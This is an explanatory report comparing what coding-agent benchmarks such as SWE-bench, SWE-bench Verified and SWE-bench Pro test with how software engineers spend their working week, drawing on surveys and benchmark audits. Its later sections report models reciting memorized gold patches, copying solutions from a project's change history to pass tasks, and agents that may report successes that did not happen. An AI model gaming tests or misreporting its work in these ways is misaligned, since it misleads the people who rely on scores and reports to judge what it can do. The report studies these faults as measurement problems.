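# What coding-agent benchmarks test and what software engineers do

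## Coding agents, benchmarks and the kinds of software work

Coding agents are AI systems that change software on their own. A user types a request in ordinary language, and the agent finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the program to see whether the edit worked, and tries again if it did not. Two well-known agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, appeared in 2025. People compare coding agents mainly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. OpenAI and Anthropic use benchmark scores to show that a new model improves on the previous one, as Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) note in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*.

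A typical task in such a benchmark begins with a written request and ends when the edited code passes some tests. A software engineer's involvement usually starts earlier and lasts longer, so passing most of the tasks may not show how much of the job an agent can do.

### The life of a software change

Python includes a component that writes a running program's log to a file. At set times, such as every midnight, it keeps the old file as a backup and starts a new one. A bug made it stop making backups permanently if the backup file already existed, which can happen when the clocks change, and the log file then grew without limit. *Lifecycle of a pull request*, a chapter of the Python Developer's Guide, uses the fix for this bug as an example and describes the steps any such fix must go through.

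Python's developers keep its code in a repository, which stores a project's files and the history of changes to them. A user who notices the oversized log file opens an issue, a written report of a bug or a request for a change. GitHub, the website that hosts Python's repository and many others, gives each issue its own discussion thread.

The programmer may need to clarify the request there, because the report can easily leave open what the component should do instead. If the backup name is taken, the component could overwrite the old backup, add to it or choose another name. A programmer who guesses wrong will write working code that nobody wanted. Such a request would be underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information the programmer needs to do the task as intended.

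The programmer then reads the existing code to work out what it does and why, which researchers call program comprehension. The reason matters because a line that looks like the fault may be there to keep users from losing old logs. After this, the programmer makes a branch, a parallel version of the code where mistakes do no harm, and edits the files. The lines that the edit adds and removes form a patch.

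*How to create and review a GitHub pull request*, from the University of Washington, advises programmers to write tests before they fix a bug. These tests should fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. They are added to the project's test suite, a collection of small programs that check whether the software does what it should. Python's developers require the whole suite to pass, including tests of parts that seem unrelated to the bug, because a change in one place can unexpectedly break another.

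The programmer now submits the patch as a pull request for others to review. According to the Python Developer's Guide, a reviewer should reproduce the bug on the old code, apply the patch, check that the bug is gone, and look for related cases that the programmer missed. Even core team members are asked to change their pull requests, and the exchange continues until the result is satisfactory. Review can also take a while to begin because reviewers are scarce. The guide advises contributors who have heard nothing to send a reminder after one month.

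A maintainer, who decides which changes enter the project, then merges the patch into the main version of the code or declines to. Passing tests are one item on the maintainer's checklist in *Accepting pull requests*, another chapter of the Python Developer's Guide. The maintainer also checks whether the change breaks compatibility with older versions without a strong reason, because somebody's program may depend on the old behavior, even if it looks like a mistake.

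Most users see none of this until the project releases a new version. Someone has to describe the repair in a sentence or two in the list of changes, and may also have to apply it to older versions that people still run. Later, someone may report another issue because the repair was incomplete or a new operating system handles files differently, and the process starts again.

Software changes at a company go through much the same stages as changes to Python, an open-source project where reviewing pull requests is nobody's job. At a company, a customer or product manager may request the change, colleagues review it as part of their paid work, and a web service may have several releases a day.

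### Four types of maintenance

Python is more than thirty years old, so most work on it alters a program that people already use. Engineers call this maintenance, which means changing software after its first release to fix, adapt, improve or protect it. Maintenance accounts for a major share of the lifetime cost of software, according to ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (2021), the final draft of an international standard published in 2022.

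Software maintenance is usually divided into four types. Corrective maintenance repairs problems that someone has discovered, such as the log-file repair. Adaptive maintenance keeps software usable when its surroundings change, for instance by updating applications to run on a new version of an operating system. Perfective maintenance improves software that already works, for instance by making a slow search faster. Preventive maintenance removes a hidden fault before it causes trouble in use. For example, many older programs store the number of seconds since 1970 in a field that will run out of room in January 2038. Enlarging that field is preventive maintenance if an engineer does it before the program fails, and corrective maintenance if the engineer does it afterward.

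New features don't fit neatly into this scheme. *Software maintenance*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, counts improvements that users ask for as perfective. ISO/IEC/IEEE have a fifth type, additive maintenance, for new functions. Adding an export button that users requested is therefore perfective under the first definition and additive under the second, so two surveys could report quite different shares of perfective work for engineers who did the same things.

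Some types of software work are also easier than others to turn into tests for agents. Corrective work usually starts with a report of a symptom, which makes a natural task. Preventive work may start with no complaint, because an engineer has to notice the danger first, and describing the danger in the task removes that part of the work. Legacy systems can also be hard to use in benchmarks. These are old programs still in use whose technology, documentation or authors are hard to find, such as the decades-old COBOL programs that process financial transactions. IEEE notes that they often lack automated tests. A benchmark that scores patches by running a project's own tests could not score work on systems without tests unless the benchmark's builders wrote them.

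### The agent and its harness

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes a coding agent when software called a harness lets it read files, run commands and edit code in repeated steps until it marks the task as done. The harness supplies the model's tools, instructions and context. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, is a harness for the model Claude.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness and the model work together in OpenAI's Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a few facts about the computer, such as the current folder, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which might be a command to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt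 and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This loop can repeat hundreds of times within one request, and it ends when the model returns a message with no tool call.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

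The loop ends when the model makes no further tool call, a rule that does not check the work. A model can stop too early or report a success that did not happen. It can also end with a question for the user, which an engineer at the keyboard will answer but which may go unanswered in a benchmark that runs unattended.

Much depends on how the harness manages context. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long session will overflow it. Codex and Claude Code both replace the earlier conversation with something shorter, and Anthropic warns that this may lose detailed instructions from early on. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) lists four things a system needs to count as an agent harness: a loop, tools for perceiving and altering its surroundings, context management, and at least one control, such as a limit or an automatic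 check, that works whether or not the model obeys its instructions. Programmers also use "harness" for the program that runs a benchmark and scores the results. De Macedo distinguishes this evaluation harness from an agent harness by timing, because it acts after the work rather than during it.

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that an update to the harness can change which tools an agent has or when its loop ends, and so change its behavior while the model stays the same. A benchmark score therefore belongs to a model and a harness together. *Position* (2026), a paper on the mismatch between coding benchmarks and the work of agents, treats this as a flaw in the measurement, because a benchmark that cannot separate the model from the harness measures something other than its stated target. This objection is fair when a company presents the score as a fact about its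 model. It matters less to a team choosing a product, since the team will use the model and harness together, provided that the benchmark tested the harness sold with the product.

### Benchmarks and field studies

In the most common kind of automatic benchmark, the builders collect issues from real projects and, for each issue, save a copy of the repository as it stood before the fix. The agent receives the issue and the copy. When the agent finishes, a program applies its patch and runs a prescribed set of tests, and the task counts as solved if they pass. An agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks it solves. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for coding agents, works this way. Every agent can face the same tasks under the same conditions, anyone with the files can repeat the comparison, and no human has to read the patches.

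In a field study, researchers observe work that would have happened without them. They sit beside engineers and note what each person does, or collect the records that the engineers' tools leave behind. Because the researchers don't set the tasks, the results can show what the job consists of. For the same reason, comparisons are hard. Two engineers rarely face the same problem, and findings from one company may not hold at another.

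Stol and Fitzgerald explain in *Guidelines for Conducting Software Engineering Research* that researchers cannot maximize all three of the things they want from a study: results that apply to many people, precise control over what those people do, and a realistic setting. A benchmark gives its builders a great deal of control but is less realistic than a field study, which offers less control. Some designs fall between the two. For example, an experimenter can let engineers work on their own projects and randomly choose which tasks they may do with an agent.

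### Construct validity

Skill at software engineering is what social scientists call a construct, a quantity that nobody can measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the term by contrast with height, which can be measured with a tape measure. A test can only measure a construct indirectly, through something people can count. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting score measures the ability it is said to measure.

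*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, an older test for language models, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. In a typical coding benchmark, the phenomenon is skill at software engineering, the task is to write a patch that resolves an issue, and the metric is whether the tests pass. The metric can misjudge the task, because a bad patch may still pass the tests. Even if the metric is sound, the task may cover only part of the skill.

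Content validity concerns that second problem, whether the tasks cover all the important sides of the ability. Berndt and colleagues argue that a benchmark that checks whether patches pass tests can provide evidence of implementation skill, but that it does not necessarily show whether an agent can understand requirements, design a system, review code or maintain existing software.

Suppose that tasks like those in a benchmark fill 30% of an engineer's week and that an agent solves 90% of them. Suppose also that the benchmark's tasks represent the real ones perfectly and that each takes the same time. The score then shows that the agent can do 27% of the week's work, but it gives no information about the other 70%. The agent might be able to do all of that or none of it, so its true share lies between 27% and 97%. In general, if *w* is the share of the work that the tasks represent and *r*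 is the resolve rate, the range runs from *rw* to *rw* + (1 − *w*). A perfect score would move the range to between 30% and 100%, which is still 70 percentage points wide. Only broader coverage or evidence from outside the benchmark can narrow it.

A benchmark may include every kind of work in the job but have a different task mix, meaning the proportion of each kind. The tasks chosen within a single kind can also be unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them would not predict how it does with larger numbers.

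A benchmark has predictive validity if its scores predict results in actual use. For coding agents, this would mean that agents with higher resolve rates also, for example, get more of their patches merged or leave fewer faults to fix later.

A narrow test can still predict performance on a wider range of work if the skills it omits correlate with the skills it covers. Employers who give job applicants a short programming exercise assume something like this, namely that a person who writes good code can probably review it too. A model's skills may not correlate in the same way as a person's, so whether this assumption holds for agents has to be tested. Agents may also be good at work that nobody has tested, so a gap in a benchmark should not automatically be treated as a weakness in the agents. Berndt and colleagues identify possible threats to validity but do not conclude that any benchmark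 is invalid. Showing that agents are bad at reviewing code, for example, would require a test of reviewing, and showing that a score is a poor predictor would require records of what happened once people put the agent to work.

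## How software engineers spend their working week

Estimating how much of an engineer's job a benchmark covers requires knowing how engineers divide their time. Much of the evidence comes from Microsoft, which employs many software engineers and researchers who study them. In these researchers' surveys, coding takes up 10% to 20% of the working week. Figures from elsewhere can exceed 60%, partly because people count different activities as coding.

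### Surveys at Microsoft

In *Today was a Good Day*, Meyer, Barr and colleagues (2019) analyzed 5,971 responses from professional developers at Microsoft. Over four months, they asked developers how they had spent their previous workday and whether it had been good or typical, according to a summary of the paper by DX, a company that studies developer productivity. The researchers concluded that developers "actually spend little time on development".

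*The Daily Life of Software Engineers during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Russo, Hanel and colleagues, 2021) reports a later survey about the same 15 activities, answered by 192 software engineers from many companies, all working from home. The table compares the survey's averages for April 2020 with the Microsoft figures for a typical workday, which the paper reprints.

| Activity | Microsoft, typical workday | Many companies, April 2020 |
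|---|---|---|
| Coding | 17% | 18.1% |
| Meetings | 15% | 8.5% |
| Fixing bugs | 14% | 10.3% |
| Email | 10% | 7.9% |
| Testing | 8% | 11.0% |
| Breaks | 8% | 5.2% |
| Code review | 5% | 5.4% |
| Helping others | 5% | 4.3% |
| Interruptions | 4% | 3.6% |
| Specification | 3% | 5.5% |
| Learning | 3% | 5.3% |
| Various | 3% | 3.2% |
| Administration | 2% | 4.7% |
| Networking | 2% | 3.1% |
| Documentation | 1% | 4.7% |

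Later papers say that Microsoft's software engineers spend either 15% or 17% of their time coding. Russo and colleagues give 17% in their table and 15% in their text. They also test whether the share in their own sample differs from Microsoft's, and their published result can be reproduced only with 17%. Since the 17% describes typical workdays, the 15% is probably an average over all workdays, including unusual ones.

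Coding is the largest item in the Microsoft column, but at 17% it takes just under seven hours of a 40-hour week. Meetings and email together take ten hours. The engineers working from home spent much less time in meetings and more on specifications and documentation. The two columns are otherwise similar, which suggests that Microsoft's engineers are not unusual in how little of the week they spend coding.

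Individual engineers differ greatly from these averages. In the 2020 sample, the standard deviation of the coding share was 17 percentage points, nearly as large as the average. When the same people answered again two weeks later, the average rose only slightly, to 19.9%, but just 15 of 183 reported the same coding share as before. According to DX, the Microsoft researchers sorted workdays into six types, including days spent mainly on coding, bug fixing, testing or meetings, so an engineer may rarely have a day that looks like the average.

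A more recent survey at Microsoft found that developers spent even less time coding. For *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar, Goel and colleagues asked developers in India and the United States in June and July 2024 how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities over the last five workdays. Communication and meetings took about 12% of the week, coding new features 11%, debugging 9%, designing new systems 6% and reviewing code 5%. In their ideal week, the developers would spend about 20% of their time coding and 15% designing systems.

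The five actual shares are the largest of the 16 but add up to only 43%, so they are unlikely to be averages. If they were, the other 11 activities would have to fill the remaining 57% of the week, or more than 5% each, although each should be smaller than code review's 5%. The percentages are probably medians, which the paper marks in its chart of the answers. The median is the value that half of the developers fall below, and medians don't have to add up to 100%. For example, if only a third of developers handled customer support tickets in a given week, the median for customer support would be zero, however long those developers spent on it. The average for coding is probably above 11%, because a few developers who code for most of the week would raise the average but not the median.

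Kumar and colleagues invited 6,000 developers and received 484 complete answers, a response rate of 8%. They presented the survey as a way to boost productivity by understanding how developers spend their time, which may have attracted people who were unhappy with their schedules. Microsoft was also conducting a security push during the survey. One developer complained that security and compliance tasks took up most of the week and left almost no time for useful features. The researchers spread the survey over a month to even out such effects, but a push that lasted all month would still have affected the results.

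### Memory, observation and monitoring

Developers who answer a survey have to reconstruct their hours from memory. Meyer, Fritz and colleagues (2014), in *Software Developers' Perceptions of Productivity*, observed developers at work and logged what they did. In the 2,650 log entries, developers changed activity 47 times an hour and task 13 times an hour. Hardly anyone could add up such short stretches accurately at the end of a week. An observer can record them as they happen but can follow only one person at a time, so observational studies have small samples, and people may work differently when watched.

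Diaries rely less on memory because developers fill them in during the day, but each entry interrupts their work. In *The Work Life of Developers*, Meyer, Barton and colleagues (2017) used an hourly pop-up window to ask developers what they had been doing. Answering took about half a minute on average, but two of the original 24 participants answered fewer than five times during the study because they found the pop-ups too intrusive. The entries were also hard to compare, since some developers named the bug they were fixing while many just wrote "coding".

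Researchers monitored the computers of 20 developers at four companies for a total of 220 workdays and supplemented the data with a diary. A program recorded which window was in use every ten seconds, and the researchers then assigned each window to an activity. Coding, which included reading code as well as editing it, took 21.0% of the recorded time. Email took 14.5%, work-related web browsing 11.4%, planned meetings 6.5% and code review 1.3%.

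A monitoring program doesn't rely on people's memory, but it misses work away from the keyboard. The developers' workdays averaged 8.4 hours, and the developers were active at the computer for only 4.3 of those hours. When a computer was idle, the researchers knew the developer was in a meeting only if the diary said so. They left unexplained idle time out of the percentages, so the true share of time spent in meetings is probably higher. In a survey for *Understanding coordination in global software engineering* (2020), developers and testers reported 7 hours and 45 minutes of scheduled meetings a week, which would be 19% of a 40-hour week.

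Developers spent another 12% of the monitored time in remote desktop sessions, controlling a second computer through a window on the first. Meyer and colleagues often couldn't tell what developers were doing in these sessions, and they warn that some of it may have been coding or debugging. The study also had only 20 participants, so the habits of one company can change the averages. Two developers from the same company spent less than a minute a day on email, while the others averaged 74 minutes.

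The monitoring and survey results differ most strikingly on bugs. The monitored developers spent 0.4% of their time in a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program so that an engineer can inspect it. Developers in the Microsoft workday study spent 14% of a typical day fixing bugs. Both figures could be right, because a developer can find a bug by reading the code without opening a debugger, and the monitoring study counts that time as coding. Surveys can record the purpose of the work, whereas window records mostly show which tool a person used. The purpose is more useful for a comparison with benchmarks, because an agent in a benchmark has to fix a bug but can choose its tools.

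Automatic logs and surveys can also differ on how much time developers spend coding. The *Global Code Time Report*, which uses data logged automatically by developers' software, finds that only about 10% of developers code for more than two hours a day. In a 2019 survey by the software company ActiveState, over 75% said they did. The gap doesn't show how much developers exaggerate, because the logged figure includes weekends, when people code less, and the two sources cover different developers. Developers may also reasonably count time spent thinking through a problem as coding, even if they type nothing.

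Older studies disagree on which activity developers do most. Meyer and colleagues mention a diary and observation study by Perry and colleagues in which coding took by far the most time. In another study, Singer and colleagues combined several methods and concluded that developers mostly search for information and read documentation and source code. Part of this disagreement may again come from definitions, since some studies count reading source code as coding and others treat it as a separate activity.

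### What counts as coding

The lowest figures for coding come from questions about writing new code. The 11% in *Time Warp* is for coding new features, and the survey listed debugging, writing tests and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) separately. In a 2026 article about how it measures developer productivity, Microsoft says developers across the industry spend roughly 15% of their day writing new code, or 25–30% if testing and debugging are included.

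*Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) reports that developers spend 11–16% of their time on active coding, according to detailed surveys by Microsoft, the research firm IDC and the software company Atlassian, but over 60% when debugging and refactoring are included. The higher figure appears to come from a 2025 survey by JetBrains, which makes code editors.

A broader definition can explain only part of that difference. On a typical workday at Microsoft, coding, bug fixing and testing add up to 39% of the time. Adding code review, specification and documentation, which few people would call coding, brings the total to 48%, still well below 60%. Customers of a company that makes code editors may spend more time coding than other engineers do, or the respondents may have defined coding even more broadly. The 60% figure is therefore a poor estimate for engineers in general.

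| Source | What counts | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Coding new features | 11%, probably a median |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Writing new code | about 15% |
| Meyer and colleagues, 2019 | Coding as its own category | 17% |
| Meyer and colleagues, 2017 | Reading, editing and navigating code | 21% |
| Microsoft, 2026 | New code, testing and debugging | 25–30% |
| Meyer and colleagues, 2019 | Coding, bug fixing and testing | 39% |
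| Bakal | Coding, debugging and refactoring | over 60% |

The right share to compare with a benchmark depends on the benchmark's tasks. A task that starts with an issue and ends with a patch involves diagnosing a fault and running tests, so 11% or 17% for coding alone may be too low. At most, such tasks represent all the coding, bug fixing and testing in the Microsoft column, or 39% of the week. If they represent only bug fixing, the share is 14%. An agent that resolves 90% of the tasks would then have shown that it can do 35% of the week's work in the first case and 13% in the second. Both calculations assume that the benchmark's tasks are as hard and as varied as the real ones.

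### How AI has changed the mix

*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) used GitHub's records of about 187,000 developers to study how access to GitHub Copilot changed their work. At the time, Copilot mainly suggested code as a developer typed. GitHub gave free access to maintainers of popular projects, so the researchers could compare developers just above and just below the cutoff for free access. Access raised coding activity by 12.4% and reduced project management by 24.9%. The change was largest among less experienced developers, according to the review of earlier research in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026).

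The comparison at the cutoff is a good way to separate Copilot's effect from differences between the people who choose to use it and those who don't. However, GitHub's records cover only actions on the site, such as submitting code or commenting on an issue. They don't include meetings or email, and they don't show how long anything took.

Vella and Blincoe's own survey seems to suggest the opposite. In October 2024 they surveyed 158 professional engineers who used AI assistants, and in April 2025 they surveyed 101, of whom 95 had also taken part in the first round. The engineers rated whether they spent more or less time on each of six tasks when they used an assistant. In April 2025, 82% said they spent less time writing code and 2% said they spent more.

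Reviewing code was the only task with an average rating above 3, which means "about the same". It averaged 3.03 in the first round and 3.15 in the second. Among the 88 people whose ratings the researchers could compare over time, no single task changed significantly, but the balance shifted significantly from creating code (designing, writing and refactoring) to checking it (reviewing, testing and debugging). These ratings can't be converted into hours, so a small increase in reviewing could be a few minutes a week or much more. The sample also came largely from the researchers' professional networks, and 41% of the first group lived in New Zealand.

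Developers can be more active on GitHub while spending less time writing code, because an AI assistant can help them submit more code in fewer hours. A third study, *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026), provides some support for this. Its survey covered 62 developers, all of whom had used AI for coding. Over 80% felt more productive and more than half said they spent less time coding, according to JetBrains' *Understanding AI's Impact on Developer Workflows* (2026). About 15% said they spent more time coding.

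The main part of the JetBrains study used two years of editor logs from 800 other developers. Half had used the company's AI assistant at least once a month from April to October 2024, and half had never used it. Over the two years, AI users typed almost 600 more characters each month than the month before, on average, compared with 75 more for non-users. AI users' monthly deletions and undos grew by about 100 a month, compared with 7 for non-users. AI users switched back to the editor from other windows more often over time, while non-users did so less often. The number of debugging sessions that AI users started did not change significantly.

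These logs suggest that developers with AI revise their code much more than they used to. Few of them may have noticed, since half of the survey's respondents saw no change in how often they edited their code. The survey and the logs covered different developers, though, so the comparison is indirect. The study also can't show that the assistant caused the increase. Developers taking on more coding may have been more likely to adopt it, and those who never used JetBrains' assistant may have been using ChatGPT in a browser.

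All three studies mainly describe the period before coding agents. The GitHub study is about code suggestions, and the JetBrains logs end in October 2024. Vella and Blincoe's second questionnaire went out in April 2025, the year Claude Code and Codex appeared, but its respondents still most commonly used Copilot and ChatGPT. There seems to be no comparable study of engineers' hours from the second half of 2026. Microsoft's article is from 2026, but it doesn't give a date for the data behind its 15% figure.

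A new survey would need different categories. Vella and Blincoe propose one called supervisory engineering work, which covers directing an AI tool, judging its output and correcting its mistakes. Without such a category, two engineers who each spend an hour instructing an agent and reading its patches could report that hour differently, as coding, code review or specification.

Agents also make hours a less reliable guide to what the job contains. If an agent writes most of a team's code, the engineers may report spending almost no time coding, even though the team needs as much code as before. A benchmark of code writing would then seem to cover almost none of the job, because the agent has taken over that part. The older surveys may therefore give a better estimate of how much of the whole job a benchmark represents than new ones that count only the engineers' hours.

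## What SWE-bench and its successors test

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real bugs and feature requests that programmers have already dealt with. Most later coding benchmarks use the same method or are attempts to fix its faults.

### From pull request to task

To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, because a programmer who changes the tests has probably added one that checks the fix.

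The SWE-bench researchers then separated each pull request's test changes from its other changes, which became the gold patch, the benchmark's reference solution. They ran the new tests on the old code before and after applying the gold patch. Tests that failed before and passed after are fail-to-pass tests, which check that the problem is gone. Tests that passed both times are pass-to-pass tests, which check that a patch hasn't broken something else. The researchers dropped candidates that had no fail-to-pass test or didn't install and run properly, which left 2,294 tasks.

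The agent sees the text of the issue and the repository, but not the gold patch or the tests used to grade its work. A task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, so a patch that fixes most of the problem scores the same as no patch.

On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines, and the gold patch adds or removes 33 lines. Finding the right place to edit is therefore a large part of the work. In the first experiments, the models had no tools for finding it. A search program chose some files, and the model read them and wrote a patch. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly the files that the gold patch changed, it resolved 4.8%.

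### Three issues and one description

A task's description comes from an issue and its tests come from a pull request, and the two don't always match. One example is sympy-18199, a task from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics.

The library's function `nthroot_mod` solves equations in modular arithmetic, which uses only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. For example, it can look for a number *x* whose fifth power leaves the same remainder as 289 when divided by 17. Since 289 is 17 × 17, the remainder is 0, and *x* = 0 is a solution. A user opened an issue because the function failed to return it. A programmer can fix this by checking whether the modulus evenly divides the given number, here 289, and, if so, including 0 among the answers.

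The pull request that fixed the missing zero also resolved two other issues and made the function work with composite (non-prime) moduli, which is a larger job than fixing the zero. For instance, the equation *x*² = 4 with modulus 15 has the solutions 2, 7, 8 and 13, and a standard way to find them is to solve the equation modulo 3 and modulo 5 and combine the results.

The programmer who wrote the original pull request knew about all three issues. The benchmark's description mentions only the missing zero, but its tests cover all three. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), models often fix the described bug correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

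### SWE-bench Verified

To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Three developers judged each task, and a serious objection from any one of them excluded it. They flagged 61.1% of tasks for tests that might reject a valid solution and 38.3% for underspecified descriptions. In one task, a user pointed out that a setting called `copy` had no effect. The hidden test required a warning whose exact wording the project's developers had chosen in a later discussion that the agent couldn't see.

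Screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the remainder for SWE-bench Verified. The best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Scores rose even among tasks of similar difficulty, which supports the view that many of the removed tasks were unfair rather than just hard.

The remaining tasks are mostly small repairs. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that 87% are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% are refactoring. The developers who screened the tasks estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for about 90% of them. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, a web framework. Verified is therefore closer to representing the 14% of a typical Microsoft workday spent fixing bugs than the 39% spent on coding, bug fixing and testing together. Even within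 bug fixing, it mainly covers short, well-described problems in public Python code.

Removing underspecified issues made SWE-bench Verified fairer to agents but less like an engineer's job. Real users had written those issues and programmers had resolved them, often after discussion. An agent that guesses when it should ask a question would lose few points on this benchmark.

### Flawed tests and memorized answers

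By early 2026, the best score on Verified had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI published an audit to determine whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each task.

They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation that wasn't in the description. For example, the tests for a task from the code checker Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function any other name fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functionality, as in the SymPy task, and another 5.1% had other problems.

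The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Brand and Denain had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% in June 2025 after inspecting 40 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve. If all 82 tasks were impossible, the highest achievable score would be 83.6%, not far above the record.

The audit also found contamination, meaning that a model saw a benchmark's tasks or solutions during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their gold patches. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a fix to Django's username check when given only the task's ID.

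A model that can recite a patch when asked doesn't necessarily use it when solving the task. GPT-5.2 provides more direct evidence of such use. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, including one whose tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had perhaps added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. Memory is particularly useful on a flawed task like this, because an agent cannot work out an arbitrary name from the description.

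Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. Earlier models may have solved some of them too, so memorization doesn't necessarily explain the whole rise. Still, a gain of a few points near the top of Verified is poor evidence of better engineering. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### SWE-bench Pro

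*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) is a larger and harder benchmark from Scale AI. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, including both bug fixes and feature requests, and the average gold patch changes 107 lines in four files. Of the tasks, 731 are public, 858 are held out to check later whether models have become too specialized in the public ones, and 276 come from startups' private code.

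The public and held-out tasks come from projects with copyleft licenses, which generally require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share that software on the same terms. The researchers expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. The licenses may have helped, since OpenAI found less contamination in Pro than in Verified. But *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that by April 2026, OpenAI was adding a note about evidence of memorization to its Pro score.

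To make the tasks fair, people rewrote the descriptions and added lists of requirements and the names of any functions and classes the tests expected. Deng and colleagues say this setup measures how well a model implements a change when given significant detail, not how well it resolves ambiguity.

The extra details didn't fix the tests. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post written the day after OpenAI recommended Pro, describes a Claude-assisted audit of 100 random tasks. The most common fault was that the tests barely checked the requested change. In one task, users should have been able to register without an email address, but the tests always supplied one. Another task's tests required a wrong answer. They applied an operator meaning "is not one of" to the number 3 and a list that didn't contain 3, and expected false.

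OpenAI reached a similar verdict five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to July 8, 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were found to be broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

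Some of the faults make scores too low. Tests can be too strict, and descriptions can omit requirements or mislead. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description called for one space and the hidden test required two. Tests can also check too little, which makes scores too high because incomplete patches pass.

The best score on the public tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have benefited from weak tests, guessed an unstated detail, remembered the answer or copied it. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in June after finding that some models had copied solutions from a project's history of changes.

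The size of the rise is also uncertain. Deng and colleagues report 43.6% for the best model in their own table, from tests of models available in September 2025, so different test conditions may explain part of the increase from 23.3%.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the outcome, because its Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on Pro in Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with 64 to 84 on other benchmarks. The earlier LessWrong audit makes it unlikely that OpenAI invented the problem. But Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published no list of the tasks it had judged broken in either benchmark, so other researchers can't check its judgments one by one or recalculate the scores with those tasks excluded.

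### The nine benchmarks in current model reports

Berndt and colleagues found nine coding benchmarks in the reports for three leading models in October 2026: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The table lists the ability each benchmark is supposed to measure, with an asterisk where the researchers inferred it because the benchmark's creators hadn't stated it.

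| Benchmark | Tasks | Ability | Main measure | Reported for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 113 | Software engineering | Tasks passed | All three |
| Terminal-Bench | 66 | Command-line use* | Tasks passed | All three |
| FrontierCode | 150 | Coding* | Tasks passed; weighted score on maintainers' criteria | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| FrontierSWE | 34 | Not classified | Automatic checks | Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon |
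| SWE-Atlas | 284 | Software engineering* | Tasks passed; separate criteria for quality | GPT-6 Astra |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | Software engineering | Tasks passed | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 619 | Bug fixing* | Tasks passed | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865 | Software development* | Tasks passed | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Vibe Code Bench | 100 | Web development* | Share of user workflows that work in a browser | Gemini 4 Argon |

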